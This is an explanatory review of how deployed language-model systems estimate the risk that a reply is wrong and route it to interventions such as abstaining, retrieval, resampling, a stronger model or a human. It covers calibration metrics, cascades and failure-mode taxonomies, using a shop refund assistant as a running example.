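# Routing interventions by predicted failure in deployed language models

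## What does it mean to route by predicted failure?

Routing by predicted failure is a way of deciding which replies from a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, go straight to the user. A separate check estimates how likely each reply is to be wrong, and sometimes why. The system then either returns the reply or intervenes by withholding it, looking up documents, generating a new reply, calling a stronger model, asking the user a question or handing the case to a person. The rule or model that assigns these interventions to requests is called the router. A fixed policy, by contrast, treats every request alike, for instance by always looking up documents. Even if the check predicts errors accurately, a router is worth having only if the whole system makes fewer errors than it would under a fixed policy, without using more resources than its operator accepts.

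Suppose a customer asks an online shop's customer service assistant, "Can I still get a refund on the headphones?", and the assistant replies that the return period has ended. The reply is wrong, and it could be wrong for different reasons. Perhaps the shop extended the period from 30 days to 60 over Christmas, but nobody added the notice to the documents that the model draws on. Perhaps the customer has bought two pairs, and the assistant looked up the older order. Perhaps the model had the rule and the dates, but counted 35 days from the order when the 30 days run from delivery, which was 26 days ago. Or perhaps the period really has ended, but the headphones arrived broken and the shop lets a supervisor waive the deadline, so the assistant should not have closed the matter itself.

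The customer sees the same text each time, but the remedy depends on the cause. Finding the Christmas notice supplies the missing policy but doesn't resolve the question of the two orders, which the assistant could settle by asking the customer. A fresh attempt may well correct the miscounted days, but ten attempts without the notice will probably all produce the same refusal. No amount of computation gives the assistant a supervisor's authority. A failure mode is a kind of mistake defined by its cause. Failure risk is the probability that the current answer is wrong, whatever the cause, so an estimate of it can be excellent without indicating the failure mode.

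### The loop

For each request, the system first collects signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, its stated confidence, whether repeated attempts agree, whether the document search found anything, and how many orders the customer has. An estimator then predicts the risk of failure from these signals, say 0.4, and perhaps the type of failure. The router picks the intervention with the highest value, meaning the expected improvement minus the downsides, and for most requests that may be no intervention.

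After intervening, the system has to check whether the intervention worked, because asking the customer which headphones they mean doesn't yet answer the question about the refund. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether models can get from the intervention to the correct action, using 540 tasks that all needed an intervention first. The model had to name the intervention and leave the action blank before it received feedback and a request for the final action. A model named Astra completed 99.07% of the tasks, compared with 99.81% when the testers supplied the feedback without waiting for the model to ask. Most of Claude-5-Sonnet's failures came earlier, often because it supplied an action before receiving any feedback. The shop assistant would make the same mistake if it refused the refund and asked about the order in the same reply.

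An intervention that replaces the first answer can lower the error count by turning a wrong answer into a right one (a rescue) or raise it by turning a right answer into a wrong one (a harm). A system that counts only rescues will overrate its interventions.

Finally, the system logs the request, the signals, the choice and the outcome, so that its operator can improve the estimator. The log shows only what happened after the intervention the router chose, not what would have happened with the others. It can also miss silent failures. A mistaken refusal produces no error message, and the customer may believe it and leave. The log will then show a closed case, and the mistake will be recorded only if someone checks for it.

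### Coverage, risk and ranking scores

The simplest router has one intervention, which is to abstain. Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair: a predictor $f$ and a selection function $g$, which in the simplest case equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Two quantities then characterise it,

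$$\phi = E[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Coverage, $\phi$, is the share of requests that the system answers. Selective risk, $R$, is the error rate among those.

Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 requests and would get 800 right if it answered them all, an error rate of 20%. With a threshold, it answers 700 and gets 35 wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 5%. This is a large improvement among the answers customers see, but the assistant answers only 665 requests correctly and withholds 135 others that it would have gotten right. An oracle, a hypothetical router that knows every outcome in advance, would have answered exactly the 800 requests the assistant could get right and made no errors.

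The 5% is also an average. The 700 answers could be 600 about deliveries with 15 errors and 100 about refunds with 20, so that one refund answer in five is wrong. The average can then change with the mix of questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on held-out questions to keep the average error rate within a limit. When they shifted the mix of question groups, the system exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials.

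Calibration and AUROC are two further properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, so about 90% of the replies given 90% confidence should be right. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only order. It is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the shop's assistant attached 80% to every reply, it would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 requests, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the score would be useless for choosing among them. If it attached 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, the AUROC would be 1, but anyone who read the 98% as a probability of being right would be badly misled.

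AUROC can also be misleading when the target is rare, as a single failure mode usually is. If 20 of 1,000 requests fail because of a missing document, a detector that flags 80% of those and 10% of everything else raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so about six alarms in seven are false. With 200 such failures, the same rates would give 160 true alarms and 80 false ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make this point about unbalanced data in general and recommend plotting precision, the share of alarms that are true, against recall, the share of targets that the detector catches. AUPRC, the area under that curve, summarises precision across thresholds. Its chance level is roughly the prevalence of the target, rather than 0.5 as for AUROC. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore a weak result when 20% of requests are positive but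 fifteen times the chance level when 2% are, so the figure means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

### Forecasts before, after and during a task

Predicting failure before the model answers saves computation, because the system doesn't generate an answer it would then discard. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide from the question alone whether to solve it or delegate it. They sampled five attempts at each mathematics question, labelled the question solvable if any attempt was right, and used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the label. When a 4-billion-parameter model could delegate to a far larger one, accuracy was 0.69 if the small model answered every question, 0.86 if the large model did, and 0.80 with the learned choice. Delegating the same number of questions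 at random reached only 0.72, so most of the gain came from choosing the right questions to delegate. Always delegating was still more accurate, but the learned choice made fewer calls to the large model.

A forecast made after the model answers can use more information than one made before. Yang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues with the distinction between P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, and P(True), the probability that a particular answer already produced is correct. Without special training, the later forecast is clearly better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, untrained methods that used only the question scored at most 0.57 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms for both choices. A score taken from one finished answer reached 0.76, and agreement among five answers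 reached 0.78. Training raised the question-only forecast to 0.80, so it can remove the disadvantage of forecasting early, at least on questions resembling the training set.

Failure is harder to predict in tasks with many steps. A more capable version of the refund assistant would look up the order, read the policy, work out the dates and issue the refund, and the operator would like to know during the order lookup if the task is going wrong. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early failure can be predicted. They ran five models on long research questions, asked for a confidence score at every step, and compared it with several measures computed from word probabilities. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below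 0.70.

They attribute this to the models repeatedly changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one abandoned line of search, with an average of 8.5 changes per run, so confidence at step five often concerned a search the model had abandoned by step twenty. In one run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four steps just before the model found the right man. Li and colleagues conclude that it is better to let the run finish and restart it if the final confidence is low. That is sound advice for a search, but it suits the refund assistant less well, since restarting doesn't bring back money already paid out.

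A monitor can also use signals other than confidence. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read the growing transcript of several cooperating agents and return a verdict of continue or alarm at each step. The model is trained to find the decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction would still have let the run succeed. It located that step with about a third of the error of the strongest commercial model they tried. This task differs somewhat from the one on which confidence scores failed, because the alarm concerns a mistake already made, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to predict how an unfinished run would end. The training data also make the task cleaner than it would be in deployment, since Zhang and colleagues filtered out successful runs that contained bad steps and discarded runs with a planted error if the other agents recovered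 from it. Such recoveries are what made early forecasts so poor in the research runs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by training on the first critical error that the agent does not later correct.

### From the reject option to the model cascade

The oldest version of the problem is in Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which considers a machine that reads type blurred by wear and noise and may decline to name a character. Chow sought the rule that minimises expected loss, or the error rate for a given rejection rate. The sequel, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives a general relation between the error and rejection rates. If a rejection incurs a constant loss $c$ and an error a loss of 1, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least $1-c$.

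Chow assumed that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities, but nobody knows them for a language model. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), his rule is no longer appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. Free text adds another difficulty, which Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) describe for image-captioning models in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. Unlike a classifier, a captioning model has no fixed list of labels to spread its probability over, and two differently worded captions may both be right.

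El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can guarantee from only a sample of labelled examples, assuming that a perfect rule exists. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the learner can reject every case on which the rules that fit the sample disagree. It then never errs and still answers a guaranteed share of cases. With infinitely many candidates, the guaranteed share can fall to zero. Even for linear classifiers, there are some distributions on which a learner that must never err has to reject every case.

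In all of this work a rejection has a fixed price and the story ends there. Yet somebody usually deals with the rejected case. *Learning with Rejection* mentions extra medical tests and, close to the refund example, passing a caller from an automated dialogue system to a customer representative. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought that next decision-maker into the calculation and called the result learning to defer. Let $m_i$ be the loss if the model decides case $i$, and $d_i$ the loss if the next decision-maker does. Learning to reject minimises

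$$\sum_{i \in K} m_i + \gamma n,$$

where $K$ is the set of cases that the model keeps, $n$ the number that it passes on and $\gamma$ a constant price for each of those. Learning to defer replaces the constant price with $d_i$, the loss of the next decision-maker on that very case. The older problem is then the special case in which the next decision-maker does equally well on everything. Their illustration is a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, working with a doctor who is poorer still. The model should keep those cases in spite of its doubts.

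*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) states the resulting rule: a model should defer when its highest class probability is no greater than the probability that the expert is right on that input. Leaving costs aside, a model that is 60% sure should keep a case that the expert gets right half the time, but even a model that is 90% sure should defer if the expert is right 95% of the time. Later work, traced in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extended the method to several experts.

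Once companies sold language models by the call, systems began passing decisions to another program, mainly to save money. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) calculated in *FrugalGPT* that a small business would pay about $21,200 a month to answer 360,000 customer questions with GPT-4. They proposed a cascade, a sequence of models in which a cheap one answers first and some requests pass to a stronger one. To identify the direction of the gold price from news headlines, the cascade tried GPT-J first. A small scoring model rated the answer, and the system accepted it if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise J1-L tried, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 answered the remaining requests. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

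*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) lists later cascades, including AutoMix, in which the model verifies its own answer, and agreement-based cascading, which escalates when several responses differ. The paper also notes that the savings are limited because small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure the system catches triggers a full run of the large model.

The headline cascade could beat GPT-4 only because GPT-4 was sometimes wrong where a cheaper model was right. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 was wrong and GPT-J was right on about 6% of the headlines. A router that escalates too readily will harm some of these cases by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and a forecast of the cheap model's errors doesn't predict how the stronger model will do. The refund assistant withheld 300 of 1,000 requests, of which it would have got 165 wrong and 135 right. If a stronger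 model rescues 66 of the 165 and harms 27 of the 135, the shop ends up with 839 correct answers, up from 800. If it rescues 33 and harms 40, the shop ends up with 793 and has paid for 300 extra calls.

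## Can a system tell that an answer is likely to be wrong?

To choose which 700 requests to answer and which 300 replies to withhold, the refund assistant needs a score that tends to be lower when its reply is wrong. Six kinds of signal can provide this score. A company that rents a model over the internet always sees the model's text and sometimes sees the probabilities the model assigned to the words. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute to produce each word.

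| Signal | Access required | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated text | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None, or one short call if the system asks afterwards |
| Self-verification | Text and the probability of the next word | One short call |
| Disagreement among samples | Text only | Usually five to ten full answers, plus calls to compare them |
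| Classifier on activations | Activations, and graded answers for training | No calls, only a small calculation |
| Question-only predictor | The question, and graded answers for training | One run of a small classifier, or a short call before answering |

None of these identifies the failure mode by itself.

### Token probabilities and self-verification

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$ to a question $q$, the two simplest scores are the total and the average log-probability,

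$$s_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(t_j\mid q,t_{<j}),\qquad s_{\text{avg}}=\frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}.$$

A reply's total probability can rank it differently from its average probability per token. A reply of two tokens with probability 0.8 each has a total probability of 0.64, while a reply of 20 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a total of only 0.36, so the short reply scores higher on the total but lower on the average. Both measures can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the assistant writes "The return period is 30 days" with a probability of 0.4 on "30" and 0.99 on each of the other five words, the geometric mean is still 0.85 per word. Some systems therefore use the lowest token probability in the reply.

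Self-verification asks the model that produced an answer whether that answer is correct. The system reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token, without needing a written verdict, and divides the probability of "True" by their sum. Probabilities of 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False" therefore give a score of 0.75. This score is the P(True) described in the previous section. It requires one more model call, which is justified only if the score predicts errors better than the log-probabilities already produced with the answer.

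*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether five small open models could tell when their own answers were likely to be wrong. It used two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, which has hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model picked the option with the highest average log-probability and then judged its own pick. The results for the strongest model, Qwen-7B, were as follows.

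| Benchmark | Score | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average log-probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total log-probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average log-probability | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-verification | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
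| TruthfulQA | Total log-probability | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

The fall from 36.9% to 27.1% on ARC-Challenge is weaker evidence for self-verification than it seems, because the average log-probability was a very weak baseline. Its AUROC was 0.555, and withholding the half of the answers it ranked lowest hardly changed the error rate. Compared with the total log-probability, which needs no second call, self-verification made more errors at 80% coverage and fewer at 50%. This comparison isn't quite even, because the total log-probability is also used to select the answers it scores, and those answers may have been better. That would explain why it made fewer errors at 80% coverage despite having a lower AUROC than self-verification (0.753 against 0.886).

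On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability was better at each of these operating points. Some of the other models did worse there than Qwen-7B. TinyLlama's self-verification had an AUROC of 0.363, meaning that its wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones, so a system that withheld low-scoring answers would have tended to withhold the right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, rewording the verification prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that a model may detect shaky reasoning but not a fluent falsehood. This seems plausible to the extent that the misconception behind the answer is still present when the model checks it. However, none of these results involved free text, and the largest model had about 8 billion parameters.

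### Disagreement among samples

If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it will often give a different one when asked again. Counting distinct replies would exaggerate the disagreement, since "the period has ended" and "you're too late to return them" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the replies by meaning first. Two replies belong to the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. Semantic entropy is then the entropy over clusters,

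$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x),$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the total probability of the replies in cluster $c$, rescaled so that the clusters sum to 1. If the system can't see probabilities, it uses the share of replies in each cluster instead, which worked about equally well.

Suppose the shop samples ten replies to the question about the headphones. Seven report that the return period has ended, two that the customer has until Thursday, and one that a supervisor must decide. With natural logarithms,

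$$SE=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80.$$

Ten replies with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, and ten that agree would give 0.

The 0.80 describes the question, so it is the same whichever of the ten replies the customer receives. A score for one particular reply would be the share of samples that agree with it, 0.7 for the majority view and 0.1 for the view that appears only once. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call a score for the question uncertainty and a score for a particular reply confidence. They recommend using uncertainty to decide whether to abstain or use a tool, and confidence to accept or rank answers.

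Without the Christmas notice, however, all ten replies will probably be the same refusal. There is then one cluster with a share of 1, and since $\log 1=0$, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were right. A hundred samples would give the same result. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed, and they explicitly exclude misconceptions learned in training and systematic failures of reasoning. The score can also flag a correct answer. Asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the clustering treated these as different answers.

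Across 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, clearly ahead of entropy that ignored meaning (0.691), P(True) (0.698) and a classifier on activations (0.687). However, a score can also have a high AUROC because it tracks which questions are hard in general. The models were from the generation of Llama 2, and the method needed ten extra answers for each question. It also compares each new reply with one member of every existing cluster, so ten replies take nine two-way comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

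Short answers may not need the clustering. In the mathematics comparison by Yang and colleagues, semantic entropy over five answers had a macro F1 of 0.75, slightly below plain agreement among the same number of answers and about level with the minimum token probability from a single answer. Numerical answers are easy to compare without a model of meaning. The clustering is more useful for the refund assistant, which writes sentences.

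### Reading the activations

A classifier on activations, usually called a probe, takes the numbers from one layer of the model as a vector $\mathbf{a}$ and computes something like

$$\hat p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from answers that somebody has already graded. The language model itself stays as it is, and once the probe exists it costs almost nothing to run.

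Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained such classifiers for six models on exam questions, calls to software tools and summaries of scientific papers. They also proposed a measure that rewards good decisions as well as calibration. Let $u$ between 0 and 1 be the weight on rejecting a wrong answer and $1-u$ the weight on trusting a right one. The best policy is then to trust an answer when $\hat p>u$, and its score is

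$$\text{EURO}(u)=\frac{(1-u)N_{\text{trusted, right}}+u\,N_{\text{rejected, wrong}}}{(1-u)N_{\text{right}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong}}},$$

averaged over all values of $u$. An oracle scores 1. On a task where half the answers are right, attaching 50% to everything scores only 0.75.

For tool calls, the model's own probabilities scored 0.53. Recalibrating them on graded examples raised the score to 0.78, and the best classifier on activations scored 0.88. The recalibrated probabilities had a lower calibration error than the classifier (0.02 against 0.06) but were less useful for deciding what to trust. The classifier's advantage over recalibration was smaller on exam questions (0.83 against 0.79) and nearly vanished on summaries (0.78 against 0.77). An operator should therefore try recalibration first, since it needs graded answers but no access to the model's internals.

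A probe can also predict whether an answer will be right before the reply is complete. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its text through the same layers repeatedly. Among replies that didn't yet contain an answer after 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. This figure is rough because the test set contained only 45 wrong answers.

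Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* that what a probe learns depends on its labels. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted an error in an earlier step of the worked solution, for example by adding 1 to the result or confusing hours with minutes. They then trained a probe to tell the corrupted contexts from clean ones. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 on three small models and on two versions of a fourth, one of which reasoned at length before answering. No signal based on token probabilities scored above 0.70.

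The models' wording did not reveal the problem. None of the four standard versions hedged in any of its 258 traces. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the scores fell at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable. The probe could therefore detect a corrupted step that the models' stated confidence did not reveal.

The same probe performed at about chance when predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The shop might have a similar detector that goes off whenever the order date in the assistant's notes is wrong. That would be useful, but if the assistant only sometimes looks up the date again, the detector alone can't identify which refunds the assistant will get wrong.

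Acting on the alarm didn't help much either. On 65 corrupted traces with one of the models, regenerating the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four and made one wrong, and a plain instruction to recheck changed nothing. The best repair varied with the type of planted error, but this finding is tentative because there were only 9 to 16 traces per type.

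Subramani and colleagues did find some information about correctness in activations when they trained on correctness directly, so this result doesn't show that activations carry none. The failure-prediction result also rests on few cases, because the standard models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, which left few right answers for the planted errors to spoil. The detection result held up when Goel and colleagues tested on problems that the probe hadn't seen, and on a type of error left out of its training, where the AUROC stayed above 0.91. But every trace was generated arithmetic with an error inserted by a program, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. They did not test mistakes that a model makes by itself, or any other kind of task.

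Supervised probes have tended to perform poorly on questions unlike those they were trained on. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on the model's activations performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. A shop that trained a probe on delivery questions would need to check it against some graded refund answers before relying on it for refunds.

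### Judging the question alone

The forecast that takes the least compute uses only the question, before the model has answered it. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025) describe an early example, HalluciBot, in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* HalluciBot is a small text classifier that predicts from the question whether GPT-3.5 will get it wrong. To make the training labels, they had GPT-3.5 reword each of 369,837 questions in five ways and answer all six versions. They counted a question as risky if any of the six answers was wrong.

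HalluciBot classified 69.5% of the test questions correctly. Since 59% of them were risky by this definition, a program that labeled every question risky would have scored 59%. HalluciBot caught 83% of the risky questions, but three in ten of the questions it flagged were not risky. The label also doesn't distinguish a question that GPT-3.5 missed once in six attempts from one that it missed every time.

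Watson and colleagues proposed using the forecast to send questions likely to succeed straight to the language model and risky ones to a more elaborate process, such as document retrieval. When they took 948 questions that HalluciBot had flagged without documents and switched them to the setting with documents, 60% of the flags disappeared, compared with 9.7% for rewording the question. However, these figures measure changes in HalluciBot's predictions, and the classifier had learned that questions with documents attached tend to be answered correctly. A fair test would count the answers that retrieval corrected.

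The labels describe GPT-3.5, so they became outdated when it did. More recent work trains the answering model to predict its own success. Yang and colleagues, for example, train a model to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. They compared their method with a probe that uses only the question, though not with HalluciBot itself. On mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, the probe reached a macro F1 of 0.71 and the self-assessment 0.85, averaged over three training runs. The decision took about 151 tokens. Fine-tuning the model simply to output the label left it with 13% of its ability to solve the problems, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it. On science questions, a model of the same size scored only 0.64, so predicting success is far from solved outside mathematics.

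An intermediate option is to probe the model after it reads the question but before it writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that the activations at the last token of a programming task carry information about whether the first attempt will pass its tests. Every such study needs to control for prompt length, because longer tasks tend to be harder. In this paper, length alone predicted success better than chance, so the analysis removes its linear effect from the activations before training the probe.

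A forecast based only on the question might flag deadline questions as risky, but it can't detect that the assistant counted from the order date instead of the delivery date.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since the system only has to ask the model for a number along with its answer, but it is often said to be too high. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to tests and training that score answers only as right or wrong. Under such scoring, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by saying it doesn't know, and sounding certain doesn't lower its score.

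The Brier score removes that incentive. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $Y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, then

$$E[(p-Y)^2]=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after training with this kind of reward, most of a model's remaining errors carried low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an obstacle to such training. A model that nearly always states the same high confidence doesn't try other values, so reinforcement learning can't reward them. First teaching the model to use a wider range, with targets taken from its own sampled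 attempts, improved both calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, seem to be better than other models at telling when they are likely to be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, with models that answer directly. The correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Across both groups combined, overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder.

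*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was the worst at 0.367. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort.

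In results from the summer of 2026, how closely the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched its accuracy depended heavily on the task. When it had to tell AI-generated portraits from photographs, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

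In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Sánchez tested how well models find facts in financial documents, asking 41 questions three times each and supplying only the relevant documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its 97 answers with a confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time, although 20 answers with a confidence in the eighties were right only 65% of the time. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than measured. But all 123 of its answers had a confidence between 90% and 100%, so even after recalibration a router would have little basis for choosing between them.

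*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap when the Ultra version of the model forecast its success on open conjectures in geometry. The model chose problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and 87 of these turned out to be valid and still open. Its average forecast for those 87 was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, but a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with those 17.

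Stated confidence can fail even to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to identify which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a router that compared confidence across models would mostly have identified which model had answered.

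The shop therefore can't tell how often the refund assistant is right when it reports 90% confidence until it has graded a sample of the assistant's replies. It would have to grade another sample after changing the model or when customers start asking about something new.

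## Which mistakes need different interventions, and can they be told apart?

A low confidence score is a reason for the shop not to send the refund assistant's reply, but it doesn't indicate which intervention to use instead. The table lists eight failure modes, each with a signal that might reveal it, the intervention suggested and that intervention's main limit.

| Failure mode | Signal that might reveal it | Suggested intervention | Limit |
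|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The search found no relevant document, or the model always fails on similar questions | Retrieve documents | The document may not exist, or the search may miss it |
| Error despite knowledge | The answer changes when the system puts the question plainly | Ask again with a cleaner prompt | This repairs only some of these errors |
| Ambiguous request | Different readings of the request lead to different actions | Ask the user | The model may not act on the user's reply |
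| Unanswerable question | The question lacks a necessary detail or has no objective answer | Abstain and explain why | Models also give this label to questions that are merely too hard for them |
| Unstable error | Repeated attempts disagree | Sample again and take a vote | The right answer has to be the most common one |
| Repeated identical error | Repeated attempts agree, but an outside check fails | Bring in new evidence or a different model | Without the outside check, the error looks like a right answer |
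| Capability gap | No attempt succeeds, even with all the facts | Call a stronger model or a person | They cost more and may fail too |
| Format or tool error | A parser or tool returns an error message | Constrain the format, run code or repeat the call | A valid format can hold wrong content |

These categories overlap. If the assistant keeps repeating a refusal because it lacks the Christmas notice, the mistake counts as both missing knowledge, which is the cause, and a repeated identical error, which is what an observer would see. A router has to infer the cause from the observable pattern, but several causes can produce the same pattern.

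Format errors are the easiest to recognise, because a program can detect them without judging the answer. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the test's parser rejected 501 of Gemini-3.1-Pro's 540 first responses because they were wrapped in the marks used to display code. The obvious repair is to remove the marks, which doesn't require a second model. For arithmetic mistakes, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) suggests running the calculation as Python code, and cites a rise in accuracy from 20.1% to 61.5%. For missing structure, it suggests constrained decoding, which lets the model write only tokens that fit a template. A template can force a refund form to include a delivery date, but it can't ensure that the date is right. Format errors may also be a small part of the problem. In *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of models in Korean, only 262 of 5,808 wrong answers (4.5%) were missing or invalid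 outputs.

### Does the model lack the fact?

A model can get a question wrong even though it has learned the answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but moved it to the Pacific when told to be factual and precise. Retrieval is the natural remedy when the model doesn't know a fact, but a different prompt might be enough when it does.

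To label the cases, they asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each trivia question six times, once taking the most probable token at every step and five times sampling at random. They counted a fact as missing if all six answers were wrong and as known if all six were right. They left out questions with mixed results, where they thought the cause of an error was harder to establish.

They then put the known questions into four altered prompts. The mildest included a request for factual answers, and the harshest placed three other questions with wrong answers before the known one. The models now answered between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

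The distinction predicted which errors a prompt could repair. Adding an instruction to answer factually, whatever problems the text contained, corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors despite knowledge but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors from missing knowledge. Part of this gap comes from how Simhi and colleagues chose the cases, because the models had answered every question in the first group correctly six times under another prompt. The experiment also didn't test whether retrieval would supply the missing facts. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that rewording the prompt is a waste of effort when the model has never given the right answer.

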